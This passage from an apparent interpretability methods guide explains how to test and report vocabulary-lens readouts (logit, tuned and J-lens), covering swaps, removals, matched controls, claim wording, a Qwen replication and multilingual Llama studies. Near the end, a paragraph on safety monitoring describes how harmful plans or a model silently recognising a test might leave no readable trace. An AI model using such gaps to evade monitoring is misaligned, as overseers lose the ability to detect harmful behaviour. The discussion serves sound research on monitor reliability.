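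### Removing the active concepts

A successful swap shows that the model can compute with the new concept, but the swap could work even if the model had not been using the old one. Removing the old concept tests whether the model depended on it. Gurnee and colleagues removed many concepts at once. At each token position, they found the ten most active J-lens vectors and removed the activation's component along each. They skipped vectors for tokens among the ten most likely outputs of the unaltered run, so that they would not simply delete the answer. The light, medium and heavy versions of the removal covered different ranges of layers.

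The unaltered Sonnet 4.5 answered nearly all the two-step questions correctly, and heavy removal reduced its accuracy to near zero. In ordinary text, the same procedure changed the next-token prediction much less at most positions. The researchers also tried 14 tasks:

| Little affected, even by heavy removal | Reduced to well below the unaltered Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|
| Multiple-choice knowledge questions | Two-step questions |
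| Finding an answer in a given text | Translation |
| Judging sentiment | Summaries |
| Judging whether a sentence is grammatical | Decoding a simple cipher |
| Picking the odd one out | Writing sonnets |

With the vectors removed, the model did much better on school mathematics problems when it could write out its steps than when it had to answer directly. This fits the idea that the vectors carry intermediate results, because the model can store those results in its written steps instead.

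These results concern the ten most active concepts together, so they do not show that the model needed any particular one. Supporting a claim about "spider" still requires removing "spider" alone.

A fair control for removing J-lens vectors has to change the activation by the same amount. In a residual stream of 4,096 numbers, ten random directions account for an average of 10/4,096, or 0.24%, of the activation's squared length, so removing them barely changes it. The ten most active J-lens vectors account for more because the researcher picked them for being active. Gurnee and colleagues used controls matched in size when they asked models to describe their stream of consciousness. Removing J-lens vectors sharply reduced the share of responses with experiential language, while other changes of the same size left it near its usual level.

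### Earlier tests of the tuned lens

Causal tests of lenses predate the J-lens. In 2023, Belrose and colleagues asked whether the tuned lens relies on the same directions as the model. They defined a direction's influence on the lens as the average KL divergence between the lens's output before and after its removal:

influence(v) = average of KL(f(h) ‖ f(h without v))

where f is the lens. Their method, causal basis extraction, searches for the direction with the greatest influence, then for the most influential direction at right angles to it, and so on. They then removed each direction from the model's own activations and measured how much the model's output changed.

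At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, the directions' influence on the lens and their influence on the model had a rank correlation of 0.89. No direction had a large influence on the lens but little on the model. A trained lens that had picked up irrelevant correlations would be expected to have such directions. The model was sensitive to more directions than the lens was, and even the least influential direction changed the model's output by at least 0.002 bits.

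A direction could still matter to both the lens and the model but affect their predictions differently. Removing it might lower the probability of "dog" in the lens and "Paris" in the model. A further test, called stimulus-response alignment, compares these changes. Belrose and colleagues replaced the content of the ten most influential directions with content from another, randomly chosen text. They then measured how similar the resulting changes in token log-probabilities were between the lens and the model, giving rare tokens less weight. On Pythia 160M, the similarity rose towards the later layers and was somewhat higher for the tuned lens than for the logit lens throughout.

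These tests assess a lens as a whole over many texts. They made the tuned lens more credible as a forecast of the output, but they don't show that the model used a given word on a given prompt. The J-lens swaps come closer to testing that because each swap should produce a specific answer.

### Readable but misleading

Later layers can erase what earlier layers wrote. Direct logit attribution, which multiplies a single component's contribution by the unembedding matrix to find which words it promotes, does not account for this (Dao et al., 2023).

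Suppose an attention block at layer 5 adds 3 to the logit of "Rome", and the MLP block at layer 9 cancels any contribution in that direction. Attribution gives the attention block +3 and the MLP block −3, and a grid of logit-lens readouts shows "Rome" only at layers 5 through 8. If a researcher removes the attention block's contribution, the MLP block has nothing to cancel and the final logit doesn't change, even though the readouts look as though the model considered Rome and rejected it.

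The erased word may still have affected the answer. Layers 6 to 8 could have used "Rome" to look up a country or a language before layer 9 erased it. We can test this by removing the "Rome" direction at layer 5 and checking whether the final answer changes. The attributions and readouts can't settle the question because they look the same whether or not those layers used the word.

A word can also persist in the readouts without affecting the answer. Veikherman and colleagues studied this in models that answer questions about images. If a model calls a red traffic light green, it may have failed to represent the red, or represented it without using it. The researchers passed the layer-by-layer scores from their rank-based logit-lens method, described earlier, to a small trained classifier. The classifier found evidence for the right answer in 84.4% of LLaVA-1.6-7B's errors and 70.0% of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's.

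The classifier makes mistakes, so the researchers also derived a lower bound. They repeated the measurement on images in which they had made the evidence harder to see, for instance by blurring the object. They assume that the classifier misses evidence on these images no more often than it does when the model truly has none. Then

share of errors with evidence ≥ 1 − (miss rate on the original images) / (miss rate on the weakened images)

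For example, miss rates of 16% and 70% give a bound of 1 − 0.16/0.70, or 77%. The actual bounds were 77.5% for LLaVA and 61.0% for Qwen.

The bound accounts for the classifier's errors, but "encoded" still means only that someone can recover "red" from the activation. Later layers may be unable to read it in that form. Veikherman and colleagues provide some causal evidence that they can. When they increased the model's attention to the object, the model corrected errors with detected evidence at twice the rate of errors without it. However, clearer images could make evidence easier to detect and errors easier to correct. Replacing "red" with "blue" in the image vectors, on questions the model answers correctly, would test more directly whether the model uses the colour.

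### Used but unreadable

The opposite error is to conclude that the model doesn't use a concept because no readout shows it. In the line-length experiment, for example, the model broke its lines at the right column while the J-lens showed no numbers. In an April 2026 study, Nadaf used function vectors to look for such cases systematically.

To obtain a function vector, Nadaf averaged the activation at the last token over 15 prompts with worked examples of a task and subtracted the average over 15 prompts without examples. Nadaf then steered the model by adding this vector to the activation on a new prompt without examples. The 12 tasks included giving antonyms, capitals, plurals, typical colours and first letters. The models were the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B, for 72 combinations of task and model. Steering counted as successful if accuracy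 exceeded 10%, the same threshold as for the logit lens at its best layer.

| | Steering succeeds | Steering fails |
|---|---|---|
| Logit lens finds the answer | 58 | 3 |
| Logit lens doesn't find it | 10 | 1 |

In the most striking cases, steering produced the right capital 88% of the time on the base Llama model, while the logit lens found it in 5.6% of examples. On the instruction-tuned version, steering produced the right first letter 96% of the time, while the logit lens found it in 4.7% of examples.

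The comparison is less direct than it appears in the table. The readouts come from prompts without the function vector, so they show what the model represented before the intervention. For the Llama capitals, the best layer was the last one, where the logit lens gives the model's actual output. The 5.6% therefore means, unsurprisingly, that the unsteered model was rarely about to output the capital.

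The scoring also differs. A readout counts only if it contains the answer's first token, but steering counts if the answer appears anywhere in the next few tokens, usually five. Nadaf also applied the lens after steering, and the best result for the Llama capitals was 7.8%. If that figure covers the last layer, the steered model can seldom have begun its output with the capital. The capital may have come a word or two later, where Nadaf took no readout. But in Mistral, steering often made the answers readable. For colours on the instruction-tuned version, the lens's success rate rose from 1.2% to 91.8%.

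Nadaf checked whether a better lens would close the gap. A form of tuned lens did so in only one of 14 cases (Nadaf counted the cases slightly differently for this check). This lens could only rescale and shift each coordinate, while the tuned lens of Belrose and colleagues uses a full matrix. The restriction seems to make the failure weaker evidence that the answer is absent, because a lens that cannot mix coordinates can miss an answer that a full tuned lens could find. Nadaf argues instead that the restriction makes the failure a stronger negative result.

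A small neural network trained to read the answers closed five of the ten gaps. For first letters on the instruction-tuned Gemma model, it had the answer in its top ten 91% of the time, compared with 8% for the logit lens and 35% for an identical network trained on shuffled answers. Three of the five remaining gaps are not good evidence that the information is unreadable, because they concern colours, a task with only about eight possible answers. A network that always lists the common colours will nearly always have the right one in its top ten, and the network trained on shuffled answers did at least as well as the real one, so the test cannot detect colour information even if it is there.

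The vectors themselves provide clearer evidence. Some of them steered the model with over 90% accuracy, yet the logit lens decoded them as fragments such as "deo", "aber" and "aday". On average, at most 3.5% of a vector's top 50 tokens were correct outputs for its task. Nadaf concludes that the vectors carry instructions for a computation rather than its answers. That would explain why they work best in early layers, long before any answer becomes readable. The logit lens is unreliable in early layers, so a J-lens or R-lens might still show words for the task, such as "capital" or "plural". Either way, someone who judged these vectors by their top logit-lens tokens would have wrongly dismissed them as noise.

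### The smallest sufficient set of tests

Two interventions are enough to support the claim that a model uses "spider" to reach the answer 8, provided each has a control of the same size. Both should be run on a set of similar prompts, with the layers, positions and strength chosen beforehand on other prompts.

| Test | Result that supports use | Matched control |
|---|---|---|
| Swap "spider" for "ant" | The answer becomes 6 | Replace "spider" with an unrelated concept, such as "guitar", at the same strength: 6 should stay rare |
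| Remove "spider" | The probability of 8 falls | Change the activation by the same length along random directions: 8 should mostly survive |

The swap shows that later layers use the direction to determine which animal's legs to count. A removal test is also necessary because an added "ant" direction might override the model's usual route to the answer, even if that route never involved the "spider" direction. If the swap changes the answer but removal doesn't, the model can use the concept when it is present but may have another way to reach 8.

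The target of the swap should have an answer that the model is unlikely to give by default. "Dog" would be a poor choice, because the model may well answer "four legs" if the swap merely removes the information about which animal is meant. The answer should also differ from the swapped-in word, since otherwise the definition of the J-lens already predicts the result. In the earlier example, the swap moves the activation by 4 × 0.89, or about 3.6 units, so each control should move it the same distance in a random direction. Several random directions are better than one, because they show how much the answer varies under changes unrelated to spiders.

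## Writing up the readouts: methods, figures and claims

A researcher has to describe the readouts, controls and interventions so that someone else can check them. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026), a call for shared guidelines in the field, asks authors to report their interventions, thresholds, datasets and code in enough detail for an auditor to recompute the statistics. For vocabulary readouts, this takes about a dozen facts, which fit into one table.

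### The methods statement

The table describes an invented study of whether a model computes the unstated concept in two-step questions such as the spider prompt. All its results are made up.

| Item | Filled-in example |
|---|---|
| Model and version | Qwen3-8B, post-trained version, with the revision number of the download; 16-bit arithmetic |
| Lens | J-lens aimed at the second-to-last layer; logit lens as a second lens |
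| Fitting data | 1,000 sequences of 128 tokens from a named public corpus, run through the same version of the model |
| Activation site | Residual stream after the MLP block |
| Normalisation | The model's own final RMSNorm with its learned scale; last-layer test passed, largest difference 0.01 |
| Layers | 14 to 24 of 36, where layer 1 is the output of the first layer; choice made on 40 development questions |
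| Position | Last token of the prompt |
| Token list | Each concept with and without a leading space, and with a capital; list complete before the first readout |
| Score | Best rank of any form at any of the 11 layers; 1 is the highest, and 10 or better counts as a hit |
| Reference | The same score for the concepts of the other 111 questions |
| Choice of prompts | The researchers wrote 200 questions. They dropped 30 whose concept has no single token and 18 that the model answered wrongly, and set 40 aside for development, which leaves 112 |
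| Result | Hits on 78 of 112 questions (70%, 95% interval 61–77%) and on 746 of 12,432 mismatched pairs (6%) |
| Examples shown | 3 of 112: the questions with the best, the median and the worst rank |
| Other analyses tried | One other token position and one longer word list, both in an appendix |

Datta and colleagues fill in the rows on the activation site and the normalisation, but some papers leave gaps there. *LLM Microscope* (2025), which studies what a model's internal states indicate about whether its answer is correct, gives the logit lens as the unembedding matrix times the hidden state. The formula has no normalisation step, so a reader has to check the code to find out whether the researchers applied one. The paper on Aya-23 discussed earlier has the same gap.

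As the row on the choice of prompts shows, the invented study drops questions that the model answered wrongly, so its 70% applies only to questions the model answered correctly. A researcher who kept the other 18 questions might well find a lower rate, and readers can see this only if the paper gives the number of questions at each stage.

Authors have the most reason to skip the last two rows. A figure with three convincing examples means something different if the researchers looked at three questions than if they looked at 112, and it also matters how they picked the examples. A simple rule is to show the best, median and worst cases, so that taste doesn't affect the selection. Readers often learn more about the lens from the worst case than from the best.

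Publishing the ranks helps more than any further description. In the invented study, a file with the concept's rank for each question and layer would have 1,232 rows. A sceptical reader could use it to replace the top ten with the top three, or leave out a layer, in a few minutes.

*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* also asks for attempts to break the result, such as rerunning the analysis with the model's weights or the labels randomised. If the analysis still supports the explanation, the explanation fails what the paper calls a minimum bar. The mismatched pairs in the table already do this for the labels. With randomised weights, the model no longer computes anything about spiders, so the hit rate should fall to about the rate for mismatched pairs. If it stayed well above that, this would suggest an error in the code or the word list.

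### Figures

The usual grid of top tokens shows only the top-ranked token in each cell. If "spider" ranks second at ten layers in a row, it doesn't appear in the figure, and a reader may conclude that it never ranked high. *interpreting GPT*, which introduced this kind of grid, called the view "reductive" and followed it with a plot of ranks.

The interface that Gurnee and colleagues used for their research shows a grid of top tokens, a map of the ranks of a few chosen words across all cells, and a line chart of each word's rank by layer. Users can also open the full list for a cell. In their demonstration, Claude Sonnet 4.5 counts to five after an instruction to "introspect deeply", and the map shows the ranks of words such as "halfway" and "done", which appear in neither the prompt nor the output. Because researchers choose which words to map, the caption should state whether they chose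 them before or after looking at the readouts, and how many other words they tried.

#### Scales and cut-offs

A rank map needs a logarithmic colour scale and a stated cut-off. On a linear or percentile scale, ranks 1 and 1,000 look the same.

The cut-off of a colour scale can change what a reader sees in a plot. In *interpreting GPT*, the colours for the rank of the model's final prediction stop changing at 100, so ranks 300 and 30,000 look alike. For the plots of the input token's rank, nostalgebraist raised the limit to 1,000. The input token often ranked in the hundreds, and the old limit would have made it look as if the model had discarded the input completely. The post explains the change, but someone who compares the two sets of plots by colour alone will think the input token ranks closer to the top than it does.

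nostalgebraist also capped the colour scale of the KL divergence plots at 30, because much higher values would have made all other differences invisible. The choice is reasonable, and the post discloses it. A caption could add how many cells exceed the cap, since the darkest colour may stand for 31 or for several hundred.

The 2020 grids also skip every other intermediate layer to save space, and the early ones omit the input because it looked so different from everything else that it was distracting. The input row matters because one of the post's main observations was that the input is suddenly lost, and nostalgebraist restored the row in the KL plots.

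#### A picture of movement through space

nostalgebraist first described the distribution as "jumping" away from the input after one layer and then moving smoothly towards the output. After readers' comments, the post withdrew this picture as misleading. It suggests a path with measurable distances along it, and KL divergence is not a distance. Besides depending on the order of the two distributions, it can be larger for a direct step than for the same trip in two stages.

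Three readouts over two tokens show this:

| From | To | KL divergence in bits |
|---|---|---|
| 50%, 50% | 90%, 10% | 0.74 |
| 90%, 10% | 99%, 1% | 0.21 |
| 50%, 50% | 99%, 1% | 2.33 |

With a real distance, the direct step could be at most 0.95, the sum of the other two. So a large KL value between two layers doesn't mean that the step between them covers a large part of some total path. A plot of KL divergence from the final output supports a simpler claim, such as "the readout at layer 30 is closer to the output than the readout at layer 10", which should come with the order of the two distributions.

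#### Examples beside aggregates

It is easy to find a single grid that looks interesting. Lincroft and colleagues ran a workshop in which thirteen philosophy graduate students without a background in machine learning applied the logit lens to Llama-3.1-8B. Of the ten who completed it, nine found signs of potentially interesting behaviour on prompts of their own. One student, looking for gender stereotypes, wrote "man: woman, king: queen, actor: actress, pilot:". The model finally predicted "co", presumably the start of "copilot", but "steward" ranked high at several earlier layers.

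The student was right to be unsure how to draw conclusions about general trends from this, because one more find is weak evidence when nine people in ten find something. To turn the observation into a result, a researcher could run the template on fifty occupations, reverse the order within the pairs, and count how often a stereotyped job outranks comparable ones.

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* handles examples well when it compares lenses. It shows six prompts side by side, states that the researchers chose them to illustrate the weaknesses of the logit lens and the tuned lens, and then gives the scores on the six full sets of prompts.

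Another of its figures lists words that became more frequent in the J-lens readouts after a training experiment. For each word, it gives the share of prompts and the share of all prompt-and-position pairs in which the word reached the top 25, both before and after training. Reporting both shares is useful because a word could have a high count just from appearing at many positions in one prompt. However, the list contains only the twenty words with the largest increase among those about ethics and reflection. A reader would also want to know how many words on other subjects rose as much, to judge how specific the change is.

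### A scale of claims

A paper can report the same readout as "'spider' ranks third" or as "the model is thinking of a spider". *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) examines how often the wording of such claims goes beyond what the method supports. It uses Judea Pearl's three-rung ladder: associations, effects of interventions, and counterfactual statements about a particular case. Evidence from one rung does not support a claim on a higher one. The paper puts the logit lens and probes on the lowest rung because both establish only that someone can decode a concept from an activation.

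In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, roughly half allowed a stronger reading than the method supports. This figure is rough because language models did most of the classification, and because it depends on how one reads verbs such as "encodes", which some researchers use loosely by habit. People checked the records for 43 of the claims against the original papers and corrected 16% of those records, mostly to fix where in the paper the claim appeared.

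For vocabulary readouts, a finer scale is more practical:

| Claim | Model sentence | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| The token ranks k under this lens | "At layer 20, 'spider' ranks 3rd in the J-lens readout of the last token." | A complete methods statement |
| The concept surfaces more often than in controls | "The unstated concept reached the top ten on 70% of questions, and concepts from other questions did so in 6% of pairs." | The same search on a set of prompts and on controls |
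| The information is present | "At layer 20, the J-lens picks the right animal out of 20 on 80% of new questions." | Correct identification on new prompts, including some with similar wording that call for another animal |
| The model uses it | "Swapping 'spider' for 'ant' changes the answer to 6, and removing 'spider' lowers the probability of 8." | Both interventions on a set of prompts, each with a control of the same size |
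| The model thinks, believes or intends it | "The model meets the stated definition of believing that the shop is closed." | A definition of the mental term and a test of everything it requires |

#### From a token to information

Interpreting a token as a concept requires judgement. On the prompt "The programmer reproduced the crash and filed a", the logit lens scores "bug" above "insect" in Qwen3.5-2B. *Sparse Readout Prism* (2026) points out that every sense of "bug" shares one row of the unembedding matrix, so the score doesn't distinguish the software fault from the animal. Its method splits a token's score, or the difference between two scores, into contributions from features that many tokens share, and reports the part these features don't explain. Without such an analysis, a paper should report the token and give its reasons for choosing a sense.

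A concept can appear in the readout more often than in controls even if the readout is unreliable on individual prompts. If the right animal reached the top ten on 20% of questions and wrong ones on 6%, the difference would be real, but the readout would miss the right animal four times out of five. Claiming that the information is present requires the stronger result that the readout identifies the right concept on individual prompts.

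"Recoverable from layer 20" is a better phrase than "represented at layer 20". Joshi and colleagues accept a probe as evidence for "Sentiment is linearly decodable from layer 12", but not for "The model represents sentiment at layer 12". Many readers take "represents" to mean that the model uses the information in its computation. Others use it to mean only "decodable", so an author who prefers the word can define it once.

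Labels also depend on what the researcher compared. If the honest answers in a dataset are also formal, a direction that separates them from the rest could reflect honesty or formality. Joshi and colleagues therefore treat a label as a property of the direction and the comparison together. For a readout, this means naming the controls in the same sentence as the concept.

#### From information to use

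Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, propose a way to report the interventions from the previous section, which can show whether the model uses a concept. They borrow a norm from econometrics, where a paper that makes a causal claim lists the assumptions under which its evidence would establish that claim. In their proposal, an interpretability paper should state whether its claim is causal, name the strategy behind it, list its assumptions, test at least one, and explain how the conclusion changes if the assumptions fail.

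For the spider swap, such a statement could be short:

- **Claim:** causal. Later layers use the "spider" direction to work out the number of legs.
- **Strategy:** a swap along J-lens vectors at layers 14 to 24.
- **Assumptions:** the swap changes the animal and little else, and it doesn't set off a route to the answer that the model would otherwise leave unused.
- **Test:** swaps of the same size with unrelated concepts, which should rarely produce 6.
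- **If the assumptions fail:** the result supports only the statement that this edit changes the answer.

The second assumption is easy to overlook. Lin and Liu cite 2024 work by Makelov and colleagues in which changing part of the activation had the expected effect on behaviour. The behaviour may not normally depend on that part, and a high success rate would not have revealed the problem.

The evidence that papers neglect such statements is weaker than the proposal suggests. In a first audit of ten papers, which Lin and Liu selected themselves, none had a section on these assumptions, though six discussed them in part. A second audit of 30 papers also found no such section, but its two coders worked only from titles, abstracts and publication details, so it can't establish what the full texts contain. Readers need the assumptions to judge a causal claim however many papers omit them, so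 the case for the norm doesn't depend on these counts.

A successful swap supports a claim about "a route from the animal to the answer". Writing "the route" implies that there is no other, which would take a search for alternatives to support. *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (2026), a stress test of claims about attention heads, gives a related warning. A component may matter for behaviour, contain a decodable concept and have a reversible effect when removed, but this doesn't justify a label such as "the carry head" without matched interventions that test the meaning it implies.

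Claims about one particular run are on the highest rung of Pearl's causal ladder, counterfactuals. Swapping "spider" for "ant" on one prompt shows what that edit did on that prompt. The claim "If the model had inferred an ant, it would have answered 6" goes further, because the edited activation may differ from the one the model would have produced by inferring an ant itself. It is safer to write that the model answered 6 after the swap.

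#### From use to thought

The 2020 post describes the logit lens as showing what GPT "believes" after each layer, with the word in quotation marks. This is a convenient shorthand for the readout, but it misleads when it replaces a description of the readout. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) introduces the logit lens as estimating "the model's belief of its internal states" and then applies it to a steering vector that makes models better at noticing errors. Such a vector doesn't come from a particular run, so its readout doesn't show something the model believed.

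At layer 29 of Qwen3-4B, the vector's ten highest-scoring tokens include words such as "Nope" and "Wait" and Chinese words for "but". Adding more of the vector also raised the model's rate of detecting errors on two benchmarks. A report can state both findings clearly in one sentence without the word, and a reader can check each of them.

Mental terms are defensible if the author defines them. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a collection of reviews that Anthropic invited, the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache write about what Claude "thinks" and about its "covert thoughts". On their theory, being conscious of information means only that it has entered a workspace from which many processes can read it. Researchers can test each part of this definition, and Dehaene and Naccache note that one part, all-or-nothing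 entry into the workspace, has not yet been fully demonstrated in the model. Readers who mean more by "thought" than this definition should not take the word as evidence for the rest.

The verb "intends" requires the most evidence. The word "trick" in a readout could reflect a plan to trick the user, a trick described in the text, or a prediction that a character in a story will play one. To claim intention, a researcher would have to show at least that the representation steers the model's actions towards the outcome in different situations, including ones where the usual way of reaching it is blocked.

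### "The model decides at layer n"

Papers often treat the first layer at which the final answer ranks first as the layer where the model decides. That layer depends on the lens. On the prompt about Mars, the tuned lens ranks "red" first at an earlier layer than the one where the J-lens first shows "Mars". If the tuned lens result marked a decision, the model would have chosen the colour before identifying the planet.

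The reported layer also depends on the cut-off and the prompts. A median of layer 20 can come from questions whose layers all fall between 19 and 21 or are spread over half the model.

| Version | Wording |
|---|---|
| Overclaim | "The model decides on its answer at layer 20." |
| Supported by readouts | "Under the tuned lens, the final answer ranks first from layer 20 onwards on the median question (middle half of questions: 16 to 25)." |
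| Supported by swaps | "Swapping the animal changed the answer on most questions before layer 20 and on almost none after it." |

The last sentence comes closest to what people mean by a decision, because it describes the point after which this information no longer affects the outcome. But it applies only to the swap the researchers tried.

### "The concept is absent"

How much a missing word should count depends on how often the lens finds the concept when it is there.

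In the invented study, the lens found the concept on 70% of questions that require it, and it gave a false hit in 6% of mismatched pairs. Suppose a researcher thinks beforehand that a model has a 50% chance of computing some concept on a new prompt, and the lens doesn't show it. The chance that the model computes it anyway is

(0.5 × 0.30) / (0.5 × 0.30 + 0.5 × 0.94) ≈ 24%

The miss is useful evidence because it halves the probability that the concept is present, but the remaining one-in-four chance is too high to conclude that the concept is absent. If the lens found only 30% of such concepts, the probability after a miss would be 43%, and the miss would be very weak evidence of absence.

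Instead of "The model has no concept of the animal at this point," a paper should write something like "'Spider' did not reach the top ten at the last token in layers 14 to 24, where the same search finds the concept on 70% of questions that require it." The detection rate is as important as the miss, because without it there is no basis for interpreting the miss.

Gurnee and colleagues find little of interest in J-lens readouts from the first third of the model. They leave open whether these layers hold nothing that the model could put into words, or hold such content in a form that the average Jacobian fails to read.

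### The limits that Gurnee and colleagues set

In their limitations section, they also report that the top tokens usually make sense in the middle layers, but that they can't interpret them at some layers and positions. The cause could be noise from averaging, concepts without a single-token name, or real content that the researchers fail to recognise. They have not measured how often this happens. Another team could do so by drawing cells at random and asking people who don't know the hypothesis whether each list of tokens fits the text. It would be useful to report the share of unreadable cells alongside any set of examples.

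Gurnee and colleagues note that a readout containing "spider", "legs" and "eight" shows that these concepts are present but not how they are related. A readout of "dog", "cat" and "chase" would look the same whichever animal does the chasing. The claim that "the model represents that spiders have eight legs" therefore adds a relation that the readout doesn't contain. Evidence for that relation has to come from the prompt, the output or an intervention.

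Some limits concern their theory of a workspace. They placed the workspace's upper boundary partly after looking at the data, and they have no principled definition that separates its contents from the prediction of the next word. They also can't predict whether the model will use the J-space for any given task. Most of their evidence comes from large production models, and they don't know whether small ones have a comparable structure.

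They are most cautious about safety monitoring. They recommend using the lens to flag transcripts for review, because it takes little enough compute to run on many of them. But they don't claim that monitoring the J-space is sufficient, or that every sophisticated plan must show up there. A harmful behaviour that training has reinforced often enough might run automatically, as line breaking does, without leaving a readable trace. A plan whose central idea has no single-token name could also escape notice. A flag can therefore be a reason to investigate a transcript, but a transcript with no flags may still involve harmful behaviour.

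### Four claims, judged separately

Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, reviewed the work at Anthropic's invitation. *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper* splits it into four claims and gives a separate verdict on each:

| Claim | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Scientific: the model has a "cognitive space" that stores some intermediate results | Persuaded, but not of every detail about its properties |
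| Methodological: the logit lens and the J-lens both find this space, and the J-lens does it better | Persuaded |
| Practical: the J-lens is useful, for example in safety audits | Somewhat persuaded |
| Philosophical: the space is analogous to a global workspace | No strong opinion |

This is a good example for reviewers, because the claims rest on different evidence. Someone can accept the results of the swaps on two-step questions and still doubt that the lens will help an auditor, who has no list of known concepts to look for.

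On the practical claim, Nanda expects the J-lens to be good at suggesting explanations that an investigator had not considered, but less good at confirming them. He also expects many false positives and would like data on how often they occur. If the lens showed signs that a model had silently recognised a test, he would be "a moderate amount" more confident that it had.

He trusts some interventions less than others. When researchers remove the vectors for words such as "fake" and then let the model write a long response, the model also becomes less likely to write those words. Since what it writes early on affects what it does later, its behaviour could change for this reason rather than because the researchers removed a silent thought. Swaps that change a single predicted answer avoid this problem, which is one reason he finds the evidence from two-step questions more convincing.

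### The replication on Qwen

Nanda and two junior researchers, Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia, repeated several experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open-weight model. They fitted the J-lens on 25 sequences of 128 tokens, leaving out the first four tokens of each. They had to write new prompts suited to the model. They scored readouts by mean reciprocal rank, converted back into a rank, and swaps by the change in the probability of the new correct answer.

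| Experiment | Result on Qwen 3.6 27B |
|---|---|
| Swapping the item that the model reports | Weak but positive effect |
| Holding a concept in mind on instruction | Moderate success |
| Grouping layers into bands by similarity | Similar bands, less clean |
| Multilingual prompts | Success with readouts and swaps |
| Typos | Success |
| Associations | Low scores, which the team still counts as a success |
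| Multi-step facts | Swapping the answer always beat swapping the intermediate concept |
| Poetry and arithmetic | Failure |

The team attributes the low scores on associations to the scoring method, which accepted only one word where several would have fitted. They checked examples by hand and found that related words ranked much higher than others. Their explanation may be right, but they arrived at it after seeing the scores. Scoring against a longer list of accepted words, fixed in advance, would settle the question.

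Nanda concludes that the core claims replicate. The results support this for the readouts, since the lens revealed unstated concepts in a model from a different company. They support it less well for multi-step reasoning, where the review finds the original evidence most compelling. In the original work, swaps of the intermediate concept took effect earlier than swaps of the answer, but on Qwen the answer swap did better throughout. Nanda suspects that the questions were too easy and used pairs, such as France and Paris, that are closely related inside the model. He suggests that errors by the team or a weaker model may explain the poetry and arithmetic results. A second attempt with harder questions could test these explanations and would take little compute. The team fitted a lens for a Qwen model of 397 billion parameters in about an hour on eight GPUs, using four sequences, though they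 checked that lens less thoroughly.

The review also reports a new finding from the J-lens, which showed Chinese tokens meaning "what does this mean" and "this sentence" in ambiguous sentences, such as the first lines of a poem that could be prose. To test whether these tokens affect the model's response, the team pushed the activations away from them. Given "A boiled egg every morning is hard to beat", the unaltered model recognised a pun, while the altered one praised the egg as a healthy breakfast.

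The review labels these completions as hand-selected and adds a count over 50 responses to each of six prompts. Recognition of the puns, rhymes and wordplay fell more when the team pushed against these tokens. But the team had picked the six prompts because the tokens were prominent in them, and 300 responses to six prompts show how much the effect varies between responses, not between sentences. Removing the tokens had little effect, as did pushing against them at any single position. The readouts support the claim that these tokens surface more often in ambiguous text than in Wikipedia articles. The pushes give some support to the claim that the model uses the tokens, but the removals give none. Nanda calls the results preliminary and notes that it is hard to rule out that such a push simply disrupts the model.

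## Worked case: do multilingual models work in English?

Models trained mostly on English can also answer in Chinese or French. A popular explanation is that they translate the question into English, work out the answer in English, and translate it back. Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024), in *Do Llamas Work in English?*, tested this with the logit lens and found English words in the middle layers on prompts that contained no English. Later studies changed the activations, the tasks and the models, and researchers still disagree about how to interpret the English words.

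### English words halfway through Llama-2

Wendler and colleagues studied the Llama-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. English makes up 89.7% of the training text, German 0.17% and Chinese 0.13%. A translation prompt lists four French words with their Chinese translations, then gives "fleur" (flower) and leaves the Chinese word blank. In other prompts, the model has to repeat a word or fill in the word missing from a sentence that describes it.

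The readouts at the last token of the translation prompts fall into three ranges. These are the figures for the largest model:

| Layers | Entropy of the readout | Word with more probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1–40 | About 14 bits, out of a possible 15 | Neither |
| 41–70 | 1–2 bits | The English word, "flower" |
| 71–80 | Low | The Chinese word, 花 |

The smaller models and Mistral-7B, a model from another company, gave similar results. The main exception was the task of repeating a Chinese word, in which the probabilities of the Chinese and English words rose together.

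The researchers avoided the tuned lens because it is trained to match the model's final output and so would hide any English stage on the way to a Chinese answer.

### Which tokens count as English

The word list starts from 139 Chinese words that are single tokens in Llama-2 and have single-token English translations, so neither language has a tokenization advantage in the Chinese experiments. In the other languages, the English words are still single tokens, but only 55% of the French words, 43% of the German and 13% of the Russian are. The Chinese results are therefore the fairest test, and English still comes first there on the translation and gap-filling prompts.

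A word's score is the summed lens probability of all tokens that could begin it. For "flower", these include "f", "fl" and "flow", with and without a leading space. For 花, they include the first byte of its encoding, which it shares with about 4,000 other characters. Both scores can therefore include probability from tokens that would continue into other words. "Fl", for example, also begins "fleur", which is in the prompt. But the researchers report that the input-language word scored zero throughout, so repetition of the French word doesn't explain the English score.

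It is fair to compare the two words within a layer, but the study doesn't compare them with other words. Scoring each readout for the other 138 concepts would give a false-positive rate, though with entropy this low, the right word is unlikely to have come up by chance. Scoring the German and Spanish words for "flower" on the French-to-Chinese prompts would show whether English is the only extra language or just the most probable of several.

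### Explanations that fit the same readouts

| Explanation | What the middle layers contain | Why the readout is in English |
|---|---|---|
| Translation | A representation of the English word | The model translates into English on the way |
| Shared concepts | A concept common to several languages | Training has placed the concept closer to English tokens |
| Lens bias | A concept with no preference for English | The unembedding matrix gives English tokens higher scores |

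Wendler and colleagues favour the interpretation that the model works in concepts shared across languages. They write that its common language is "concepts that are biased toward English", and that English is a pivot language only in a semantic sense.

They support this with a measure called token energy. Its square is the mean squared cosine between an activation and the rows of W_U, divided by the same mean among the rows themselves. Token energy stays near 20% until layer 70 and then rises to about 30%, so the ratio rises from about 4% to 9%. Middle-layer activations can therefore hold a lot of content that doesn't affect the readout. That content could include a language-neutral concept, but token energy doesn't show whether it does.

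Lens bias could explain why the concept appears in English, but not why the right concept appears, because a lens that favoured English in general would raise "river" and "table" as well as "flower". The rows of W_U have an average length of 1.52 with a standard deviation of 0.23, which the researchers describe as roughly a sphere. But a row one standard deviation longer than average gives a 15% higher logit at the same angle. This would raise a logit of 20 to 23, making the token 20 times as likely relative to the others. Reporting row lengths by language, or subtracting each token's usual score at that layer, would show how much this bias contributes.

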